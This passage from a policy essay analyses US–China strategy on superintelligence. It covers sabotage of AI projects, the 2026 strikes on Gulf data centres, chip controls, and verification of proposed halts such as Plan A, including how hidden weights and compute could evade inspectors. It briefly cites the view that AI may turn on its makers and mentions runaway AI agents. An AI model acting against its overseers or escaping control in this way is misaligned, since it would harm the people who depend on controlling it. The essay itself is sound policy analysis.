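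In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not bring a strategic monopoly. An attacker would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in an enormously complex operation that it could never rehearse under real conditions. The defender could build decoys, move its weapons at random, isolate its command systems and find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a state with huge economic and military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or to turn societies against themselves.

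Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one independently. On average three survive, and the attacker has only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.965% chance of destroying each warhead. The attacker's best hope would be a single weakness it could exploit to disable all the warheads at once, so it matters a lot whether command systems can be kept isolated. Fearon thinks they can. *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves more room for surprise, because a superintelligence might invent weapons nobody has thought of yet.

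If Fearon is right, the loss from letting a rival cross the line (L in the decision rule) is much smaller than subjugation, though it might still be serious. A country that can deter an invasion of its own territory may be unable to protect Taiwan, its shipping or its power stations from a rival with subnuclear dominance. But it would be hard to justify a large risk of nuclear war to prevent such losses.

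Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, focuses on what leaders believe about AGI rather than what it can do. Even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, a leader who thinks a rival will soon be capable of one may attack first. Brundage warns in the same collection that such a leader may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first". Mueller's point holds even if Fearon is right about the technology, because Fearon's argument will restrain only leaders who know and believe it. Neither government can test that argument without fighting a nuclear war.

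Announcing a red line could make this worse. A government that calls recursive self-improvement intolerable also tells its own officials and voters to see it that way. If Fearon is right, the government may then feel bound to fight over an advance it could have survived. Kennedy's warnings in September 1962 limited his options over Cuba in much the same way.

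## Sabotage, air strikes and chip controls as ways to set a rival back

Even a government certain that its rival was close to decisive AI would need a target whose loss would set the rival back. In Cuba the missiles were the advance, and it ended when the Soviet Union shipped them home. An AI advance has several parts, and an attack would affect some much more than others.

| Part of the advance | What an attack could do | What would remain |
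|---|---|---|
| Chips | Destroy those at the sites it reached | Chips elsewhere, and new ones from the factories |
| Electric power | Cut off a site until engineers repaired the supply | The rest of the grid, and any working generators |
| Model weights | Destroy the copies it reached | Every copy stored somewhere else |
| Methods | Very little | Whatever researchers remember, wrote down or published |
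| Trained people | Kill some or frighten them away | Everyone else who has done the work |

Chips and power equipment are the easiest targets, but a rich country can replace them. Model weights cost almost nothing to copy. Researchers who survived an attack could also use their knowledge of the methods to rebuild. Robert Johnson saw the same problem in 1964, when he concluded that China could rebuild its nuclear plants as long as its scientists survived.

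### The case that AI is easy to disrupt

Hendrycks and Khoja base their case for MAIM mainly on the chips. A frontier model requires hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground, out of reach of conventional weapons. They also think a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Developers could protect themselves against all of this, but doing so would slow their research, and a company in a close race might not accept the delay.

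Delaney adds that copying would not help if China corrupted an American model during training, because every later copy would carry the fault. Even claiming to have done so might make the American government hesitate to use the model for military work, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from. This is probably the best argument that sabotage could damage the weights themselves. But once the developer found the problem, it could train a clean model or go back to a version from before the intrusion.

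### Delay without denial

In the MIRI critique, Abecassis distinguishes denial from punishment. A state can try to convince its rival that the project will fail (denial), or that even success would leave the rival worse off, for example because of sanctions (punishment). Denial is usually less escalatory because it stays close to the activity in dispute. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but Abecassis thinks sabotage can only cause delay.

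Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to the last good version. An attacker who targeted the hardware would have trouble reaching enough of it. Abecassis gives the example of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. The attack succeeded, but it probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. AI chips would be harder to hit all at once, because different companies make and operate them, and an operator who noticed the attack could turn off the power.

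Losing 11% of the chips would stretch a 90-day training run to about 101 days, if the developer lost no work. But Stuxnet's makers wanted it to stay hidden, so the damage it did is a poor guide to what an open attack could destroy. Air strikes could do far more damage to each site, though the attacker would face diplomatic consequences and risk war.

In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that air strikes could reach enough sites. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The three researchers also feared that MAIM would encourage states to rush, since one that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack.

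The two sides are partly talking about different targets. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a single large training run depends on a few enormous sites, so an attacker could stop the run by hitting only those. But a country's whole AI industry is spread over many more sites, as Rehman and colleagues rightly point out, and an attacker might have to hit hundreds of them to keep the developer from moving the project. Wildeford and Delaney also argue, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that a developer can rebuild a data centre or continue training at another one.

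### A training run on a quarter of the chips

Some arithmetic shows how much time an attack might buy. A three-month training run takes a year if the developer has to start it again on a quarter of the chips. More generally,

time to finish = full-speed time still needed ÷ fraction of the chips available.

Suppose that the attack comes halfway through the run, when the developer would otherwise have finished in a month and a half.

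| What the developer has after the attack | Months to finish | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of its chips, no saved copy of the model | 12 | 10.5 |
| The same, but with all its chips replaced after six months | 7.5 | 6 |
| A quarter of its chips and a saved copy | 6 | 4.5 |
| Half its chips, after taking some from other work, and a saved copy | 3 | 1.5 |

The cases in the first two rows are the least likely, because developers save copies of the model throughout a training run and can store them at another site. These two cases are also the only ones that meet Delaney's standard of a six-month delay. In all four cases the developer still ends up with the model it was trying to build, even when three-quarters of its chips are destroyed. It may finish sooner than the table suggests if its researchers find better methods in the meantime.

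In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, people play the governments and companies involved. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even air strikes stop AI development in an exercise. He admits that the sample is small, and the results depend heavily on what the games' designers assume about sabotage.

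### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran provided some real-world evidence in March 2026, at the start of its war with the United States and Israel. Its drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, part of Amazon's cloud-computing division, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military.

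Early reports made the damage look manageable. According to Fortune (2026), AWS said on 2 March that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the Emirates and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and firefighting had caused water damage. By the next evening, the company said recovery in the Emirates was progressing.

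Six months later, AWS gave up on part of that recovery. On 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three "availability zones" in the Emirates (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). These zones are separate groups of data centres, meant to keep a failure in one from spreading to the others. The company said the same of its entire Bahrain region. The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the company's services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Either the first reports had understated that damage or later strikes had added to it.

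Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that the affected sites were still offline in mid-September. AWS was replacing the equipment and promised an update "in the coming months", but gave no date for restoring service.

By September, AWS said, most customers were operating from other regions, where they had restored backups or copied data that was still accessible. The unrecoverable data existed only at the damaged sites. An AI developer that kept its weights in one place would be taking the same risk, but could avoid it cheaply by storing copies elsewhere.

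Moving a large training run would be harder than moving a bank's records, because the run needs tens of thousands of chips working together, and few companies have that many idle. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner firm, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. In an emergency, though, a developer or its government could take chips from paying customers. A state that believed it was close to decisive AI would probably do this despite the expense.

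Relatively cheap weapons put large commercial data centres out of service for more than six months, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that such sites are vulnerable. But the attacks did not seriously threaten Amazon's ability to build elsewhere. The company planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

The attacks in the Gulf are also weak evidence of whether a state would strike a nuclear rival's own territory. Iran was already at war, and the data centres were in two small countries without nuclear weapons. They belonged to an American company, not the American government, and like the Soviet missiles in Cuba, they were on foreign soil. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Virginia would carry a much greater risk of nuclear war.

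The attacks may also make future data centres harder to strike. The Emirates is now considering building them underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If it can do so at a reasonable cost, that would weaken Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that data centres are too big and hot to bury.

### What chip controls have done to China

The United States has been coercing China over AI without air strikes. Since October 2022, it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. These controls can slow China's access to new chips, but they don't remove the chips it already has.

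By Epoch AI's figures, Google's 2026 building in Omaha gets about three times as much computing from each megawatt as Huawei's site at Horinger, or a little over twice as much if all of Horinger's racks are in use. Chip controls are probably a large part of the reason, since they keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. A Chinese developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but it has to buy the extra chips and find the electricity to run them.

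The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, and in spring 2026 Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about seven months. These estimates are too rough to show a small change, and both could miss unreleased models. Still, they show no sign of a rapidly growing gap after more than three years of controls. China might have caught up entirely without the controls, but there is no way to test this.

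Chinese companies have also found substitutes. Horinger runs on Huawei's own chips, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to use Huawei chips at its new site. China would probably have wanted its own chip industry anyway, but the controls give Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Their purchases help pay for better Chinese chips, so the controls could become less effective the longer they stay in place.

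A shortage of chips could hurt China more once AI systems do much of the research. A country's chips limit how many AI systems it can run as researchers, so a state with the same model but a fifth of the compute would have far fewer. China could therefore fall further behind later, even if the gap between today's models is modest.

Chip controls would also make an attack more effective. Suppose a country's stock of chips normally doubles every seven months, the rate at which the record for a single site has been doubling. An attack that destroyed three-quarters of the stock would set the country back two doublings, or 14 months. If controls had halved the rate of growth, recovery would take 28 months. A complete block on chip supplies could prevent recovery for as long as it lasted. But the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, so the United States depends on the same supply chain,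 which China could threaten too.

By late 2026 the chip controls had made Chinese AI more expensive and probably slower, but Chinese developers were still close behind. The controls have at least been a fairly safe form of coercion. Washington did not need a photograph or an intelligence breakthrough to impose them, and they have not started a war.

### Whether delay is enough

Rehman and colleagues argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might not stop a determined rival. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme anyway, so it might as well keep going and lose the programme only if the attack comes and works.

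This objection overlooks some of what a state would gain by stopping. The state would keep its data centres, which it could use for medicine, banking and ordinary software, and it would avoid whatever followed the first attack. But the objection is strong if the state expects to win the race or thinks its rival would continue in secret.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection even if no attack came, which would leave less for research. They hope this pressure will delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify. They also doubt that any state would race at all costs against opponents who kept escalating. Abecassis partly supports this view, since he thinks cautious leaders might abandon a project that sabotage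 would probably ruin, even if the possible gains were enormous.

If the threat of sabotage leads a state to spend two years burying its data centres and guarding its networks, the state loses time once but is harder to sabotage from then on. The threat may therefore slow a rival now and leave everyone less able to stop it later, when its AI is more dangerous.

Delaney's odds, introduced earlier, put a rough number on all this. The chance that China would fear disempowerment and then delay American AI by at least six months is

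0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

He gets his figure of about 25% by multiplying this by another 60%, the chance that the United States would then back down. That leaves about 17% for a more alarming outcome, in which China has done serious damage, the United States refuses to back down, and the confrontation continues. The threat might also work without any attack, because the United States might decide not to race if it expected to back down.

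A six-month delay would help a leading country trying to reach decisive AI more than a trailing country trying to preserve the status quo. If the United States were seven months ahead, a Chinese attack that set it back six months would leave the two almost level. The United States would then have reason to fear China, just as China had reason to fear the United States before the attack. If the United States set China back six months instead, its lead would grow to 13 months, which it might use to reach decisive AI first.

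The decision rule from the first section treated q as the chance of stopping the rival. If an attack can only delay it, the rule needs another factor, v, the chance that the time gained changes the outcome. Acting is then the better choice only if

p × q × v × L > C,

where q is now the chance that the attack causes the delay. In the earlier example with good evidence and an exposed target, the feared loss had to be about 1.4 times the cost of acting. If v is 0.3, it has to be about 4.6 times the cost.

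An attacker could try to prevent a rival from building decisive AI, rather than only delay it, by attacking again whenever the rival recovered. If each attack carried a 5% chance of nuclear war, attacking every six months for five years would carry a total risk of about 40%. The attacks would probably also become less effective, since the rival would move or protect whatever survived.

Stealing the leader's model weights might help a lagging country more than destroying the leader's facilities. A reader's reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests treating weight theft as a form of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would also cause no physical damage for the leader to avenge. But it wouldn't help a government that mainly feared nobody could control the AI, because a second copy would then exist.

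### Preparing to withstand a rival's advance

If coercion mostly buys time, a government could spend its effort on surviving the rival's advance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient to attack and to develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave American leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

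Mazarr recommends something similar, with more emphasis on reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch China's progress closely, keep investing so that it doesn't fall far behind, and protect its infrastructure and networks. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence held because each side could still retaliate after being hit, so neither could gain by striking first. MAIM requires both sides to leave their AI projects open to a first strike.

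Under the decision rule, preparation gives both governments less reason to attack. Spare capacity and well-protected sites lower the rival's q, which makes an attack less attractive to it. If a country can also keep its power stations and armed forces working during AI-enabled attacks, its own L is lower and it has less reason to attack first. It can start preparing without knowing how close its rival is to decisive AI, so it does not have to find a trigger.

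The strategy's weakness is that decisive AI is, by definition, something rivals can't withstand. A government that plans to withstand a rival's AI is betting that no AI will be decisive against a well-prepared state. Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons will still deter makes that a reasonable bet. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with years between a discovery and its military use, but he accepts that a single profound threshold could change the calculation. Fast enough recursive self-improvement would be such a threshold.

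Preparation also conflicts with MAIM. Delaney lists steps that supporters of MAIM might take to keep sabotage possible and limited, such as building data centres far from cities and critical infrastructure, and deliberately stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. These steps would make a Chinese attack less likely to kill many people or start a war. But a network that Chinese intelligence can enter is also open to other capable hackers, who might care much less about strategic stability.

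Some forms of protection would raise tensions. Mazarr's list includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, and a rival that could no longer see those parts might assume they held something dangerous. Spare transformers, stored chips and backups in several places would help a country recover without hiding anything. A rival could still count the country's data centres from above but would gain less by destroying them.

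## A negotiated halt between the United States and China

Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba under terms he agreed with Kennedy, without anyone bombing them. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement in which the United States and China both stopped, or at least slowed, the AI work that the other feared. Like sabotage, an agreement would only gain time, but neither government would have to risk a war to get it.

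### Three proposed deals

The rough interim deal from the first section would be the quickest to reach. A president alarmed about recursive self-improvement would press American companies to accept common limits and offer China a matching slowdown. Each government would monitor the other with the methods it already had. Supporters want the deal to last only until engineers can build something better. They have not settled exactly what the companies would stop doing, and they want people to work on that before a crisis starts.

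The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a far more detailed agreement, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The research group offers this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the plan, explained its terms in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The two countries would ban rapid self-improvement driven by automated research but let ordinary research continue. Companies would publish how they train their models, but their customers' conversations would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and every other party could verify what they were doing.

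The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Abecassis's critique of MAIM, has proposed a stricter treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the compute used in training and prohibit dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. The halt would last until development could continue without risking catastrophe.

The times in the last column below are rough inferences from what each deal would leave in place.

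| Proposal | What stops | Who checks, and how | How soon a party could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim deal | The fastest frontier work, on terms nobody has yet written | Each government, mostly from outside | Within days, because the chips, weights and staff are all still there |
| Plan A | Runaway automated research | National regulators, with rivals able to audit research and data centres | Within days on the old chips, but without those added since the deal |
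| MIRI's treaty | Training above a compute limit, and dangerous research | The coalition, by tracking chips and checking how owners use them | Within weeks or months, if research teams have broken up |

A stricter deal can give a cheat more to gain. Kokotajlo argues that under Plan A, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. Under MIRI's treaty the open projects would have stopped, so a secret project would gain on them by making any progress at all. But a cheat under Plan A could read everything its competitors published and add its own discoveries, which weakens Kokotajlo's argument.

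Plan A would also let each side undo part of the other's progress if the deal collapsed, by destroying the chips the other had added since signing. Each side might hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or the new data centres might be built in third countries. Kokotajlo's team suggests, for example, American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each site would be next door to the rival, which could destroy it without attacking the owner's territory. The plan would thus deliberately recreate a feature of the 1962 crisis that AI lacks, since the Soviet missiles were in Cuba rather than on Soviet territory.

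This arrangement depends on both governments staying calm. A false alarm like the one about the Chinese ship could lead one of them to use its kill switch, and the other would probably respond by using its own. A state planning to cheat would also have good reason to disable the switch first.

### What inspectors could establish

A government checking a halt would have to answer four separate questions.

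| Question | What would help to answer it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Has the state declared all its large data centres? | Satellites, chip sales, spies | Small or disguised sites |
| Has each data centre declared all its large computing jobs? | Comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done | Many small jobs hidden in the margin of error |
| Is each declared job what its owner says it is? | The model's data, code and training records | Forged records, or refusal to reveal trade secrets |
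| Does the resulting model stay within the agreed limits? | Tests of dangerous abilities | Abilities that the tests miss or that later training adds |

Kokotajlo's team thinks the first question is manageable because about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that states could declare. The remaining 1% would still be about 200,000 chips, based on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though they would be spread among many owners and countries.

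The second check becomes less reliable as the limit gets lower. Under the same assumptions as for Horinger, 100,000 H100 chips perform about 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 95% of those operations, the remaining 5% would be 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An owner could not hide a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in that gap, but could hide 23 runs of 10<sup>24</sup>, the strictest limit among the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

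A strict limit also makes the first check harder. About 220 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days while drawing roughly 0.3 MW, far below the 10 MW at which satellites become useful for finding sites. A treaty with such a limit therefore has to track chips from the factory onwards.

Once inspectors had found a chip, they could record its serial number, seal its rack, return later to see whether it had moved, and meter its electricity. The easiest promise to check is that an entire site is off, because a data centre with no power is not training anything and inspectors can see that its fans have stopped.

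Few governments would accept that for long, because the same chips run services that people pay for. All three proposals would let at least some of this work continue, so inspectors would have to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. Kokotajlo's team suggests an interim rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research. It also wants "inference-only" kits, hardware added to existing chips so that the chips could run a finished model but not train a new one.

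Neither measure would be enough to stop automated research, which consists largely of running finished models. An inference-only chip allows that, and a company could set up a customer that was really its own laboratory. Inspectors would need to know who the customers were and, at least roughly, what they were asking the models to do. The kits would still make cheating harder, since a laboratory that wants a better model eventually has to train one.

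### The copies nobody can count

Inspectors could watch a company wipe every drive in a building, but they could not prove that it had no other copy of the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. That drive would be easier to hide than the Soviet warheads that American intelligence never found in Cuba, which filled a cargo ship.

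A halt is valuable largely because hidden weights are of little use without chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the trillion-parameter model would take at least 25 of them. A secret site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, could run at most 400 copies.

But each copy can work on many tasks at once, so 400 copies with ten tasks each could do the work of the thousands of AI researchers that Hendrycks described. Those AIs would also need chips for their experiments, and they would be competing with laboratories that had many times more. Monitoring chips could therefore keep a secret project small, but it couldn't rule one out.

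Researchers also cannot hand back what they know. A treaty can forbid work on a method and break up the teams that developed it, but they could start again if their government asked them to. People are also the most likely source of a leak about a violation. One engineer could hide a drive, but a secret training project would need many staff, any of whom might talk. This is a good reason for any deal to protect whistleblowers, as Kokotajlo's team recommends for national law.

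### Built and unbuilt tools

Most of the tools that already work are for monitoring from outside, such as satellite images and records of chip sales. In the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo was still urging engineers to build and test the tools needed for inspection from inside: verification hardware, inference-only kits, and auditing tools that check a company's work without exposing its secrets. Researchers have also designed chips that report on their own use and cryptographic proofs of training, which a developer would use to show that a declared run produced a particular model. Governments have not yet relied on any of these in an agreement.

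Supporters of the interim deal estimate that fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, and expect that number to grow a hundredfold or more once governments are frightened. They therefore think the most elaborate verification systems can wait, especially since no government would trust those systems on the first day of a crisis. They would rather people prepare inspection procedures, chip records and satellite monitoring now.

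Kokotajlo wants companies to start on the hardware immediately. His team estimates an initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, less than 5% of what Amazon planned to invest in 2026. The hardware would also add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, but delay would make an early deal cruder, because without devices inside the data centres, inspectors would have trouble telling whether chips were training models or running them for users. The two governments would have to shut down whole sites, at great expense, or take each other's word for what the chips were doing.

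### Who would give the order

Khrushchev could bring the missiles home because they belonged to the Soviet armed forces, which took his orders. Private companies build most frontier AI, own the models and employ the researchers, and they are outside an American president's chain of command. Congress could pass a law to stop them, but it has not passed the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI development.

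The interim deal would rely first on companies volunteering, with the government offering rewards or threatening penalties. Each company would worry that a competitor might keep going after it stopped. An order binding all of them would remove that worry about American competitors, but not about China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* starts from this problem. The American government finds that it can't control events while the race continues, so the plan centers on a joint regulatory regime with China.

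Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Supporters of the interim deal similarly estimate that China would take 10 to 14 months to reach the level at which the United States stopped, longer than the present gap, because it would no longer have newer American models to learn from. If they are right, Washington could stop first and still have most of a year to find out whether Beijing would follow. Stopping first would be a poor bet if Chinese companies already had better methods than their public models suggest.

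China's leaders probably have more power over their companies than American leaders have over theirs, though DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei also have customers and investments to protect. But Beijing could not recall models that those companies have already published, such as DeepSeek-R1.

Other governments would also have to cooperate. Plan A would begin with the two leading powers and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Khrushchev could overrule Castro, but neither Washington nor Beijing can simply overrule the Netherlands. Taiwan could bargain over its own terms if it controlled the leading chip factories.

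An order to private companies also doesn't bind the state that issues it. A government could publicly halt its companies' work, take over their best models and continue in a military laboratory. Inspectors would therefore need access to government sites too, which would expose more secrets than inspecting commercial data centres.

Someone would also have to decide when development could start again. Kennedy and Khrushchev had an easier task, since nobody had to decide how many missiles could safely return to Cuba. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a partly sympathetic critique, objects that Plan A describes in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's compute but contains almost nothing on decision procedures. The plan's appendix on failures supports this worry. In several of its imagined disasters, the monitoring works, but regulators defer too much to companies, or officials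 underestimate a risk because they want the project to succeed.

### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr would not halt AI development. His approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines a promise not to attack with intelligence-gathering, continued investment and protection against attack, all on the assumption that both countries keep developing AI. He thinks the most likely dangers are a series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen or a model causing harm on its own. A strike by either country on the other's data centres would not remedy those.

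Mazarr proposes that the two governments cooperate on dangers both fear, including AI-made biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint in using its new capabilities, so that China had less reason to expect subjugation. At home, it would train people and organisations to keep essential services running, even in a degraded state, and improve its ability to identify who was behind an attack.

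A promise not to attack would be much easier to agree on than a halt because nobody would have to stop work or admit inspectors to a laboratory. But it would be almost impossible to verify, since there would be nothing to count and the first evidence that a government had broken it might be the attack itself. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough, so he emphasizes resilience most.

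He also reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model, and they don't see a moment of strategic defeat approaching. That view supports restraint for now, but it also makes it harder to persuade Beijing to accept a halt, because China would have to give up growth to avoid a danger it does not think is close.

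Kokotajlo thinks governments have a motive to halt AI development that they did not have with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons seldom threaten the state that owns them, but he thinks AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under present conditions. A government that believed this would want a halt even if its rival cheated a little, while one that did not would care mainly about who was ahead when the halt began.

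### The talks in 2026

By the end of November, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. AI was on the agenda, but the agreements the two governments announced did not include a halt.

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two sides had just held their first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations. Days earlier, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described a proposed system for flagging incidents that threatened national security. After the Washington summit, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new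 AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China called it the "AI Dialogue", according to the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference may be only a matter of taste, but a notification system will need a shared idea of what it covers. In 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union left "offensive" undefined and then argued for weeks about bombers.

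On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next talks should include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments had not announced a separate date for the November talks.

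EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. The pledge is welcome, but outsiders have no obvious way to check whether a person or a machine made a decision inside a command post.

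The two countries kept competing while they negotiated. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department extended its chip controls to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

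The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963 much more than the bargain of October 1962. It might stop Beijing from mistaking a runaway American AI agent for a military attack, if Washington knew about the agent and chose to tell Beijing. Australia learned of OpenAI's break-in about three months late, so a government-to-government channel will be slow unless companies report quickly to their own governments.

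Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis begins. The talks of 2026 come closer to that modest aim than to any of the three proposed deals. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would still expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

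### Cleaner than Cuba, or only a pause

A halt could in one respect be easier to verify than the withdrawal from Cuba. The Americans counted the departing missiles once and had to hope there were no others. Under a halt, inspectors could stay at the sites holding the chips and read the power meters every day, and any site that restarted would draw power and heat up. Since the chips would remain in known places, neither side would have to prove that it had got rid of them.

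A halt that bound both countries would also be easier to accept than the terms of 1962, when Khrushchev retreated in public and the United States kept secret its agreement to remove missiles from Turkey. Companies would keep their data centres and could still sell much of what they had built.

The trouble is that each side would also keep nearly everything it needed to start again. Iran was in the same position after the 2015 deal, which the United States left within three years. A halt in AI would hold only as long as both governments preferred it to the race. To deter cheating, it must satisfy

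time from restart to decisive AI > time to detect the restart + time to respond.

The time the leading country would need to reach decisive AI could shrink during the halt. Suppose it stopped when it was twelve months away. If its stock of chips then doubled every seven months, the recent pace for the largest single site, it would have ten times as many after just under two years. If research sped up in proportion, the remaining twelve months of work would take about five weeks, and inspectors might need that long just to agree on what they had seen.

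Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calls this accumulation "dry tinder" and points out that the harm depends on what would have happened without a deal. If an uncontrolled race was already 99% likely to end in human extinction, making it faster could hardly raise the risk. But if a shortage of chips would have kept self-improvement slow, and the risk was 10%, a failed deal could create the explosion it was meant to prevent. In the earlier model of research speed, with people out of the process and experiments taking a fifth of the original time, research runs five times as fast. Ten times as many chips could cut the experiments to a fiftieth of the original time, and research would run 50 times as fast.

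Plan A's kill switches are meant to deal with this by destroying the new chips, but researchers would keep what they had learned in the meantime. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model to a third each year, two years of research under the deal would let the original chips do nine times as much. Plan A would also publish those methods, so both sides would restart with them. MIRI's treaty would reduce the problem by stopping the research, but a ban on research is harder to monitor than a ban on using chips.

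Some participants in the debate over Plan A would go further and destroy a large share of existing chips in both countries, or dismantle part of the supply chain that makes them. One of them thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years. Such a deal would be the nearest AI equivalent to shipping the missiles home, because a government that broke it would have to rebuild factories before it could race. It would also be the hardest deal to sign, since each side would have to destroy its known chips while relying on the other's promise that it had no hidden ones.
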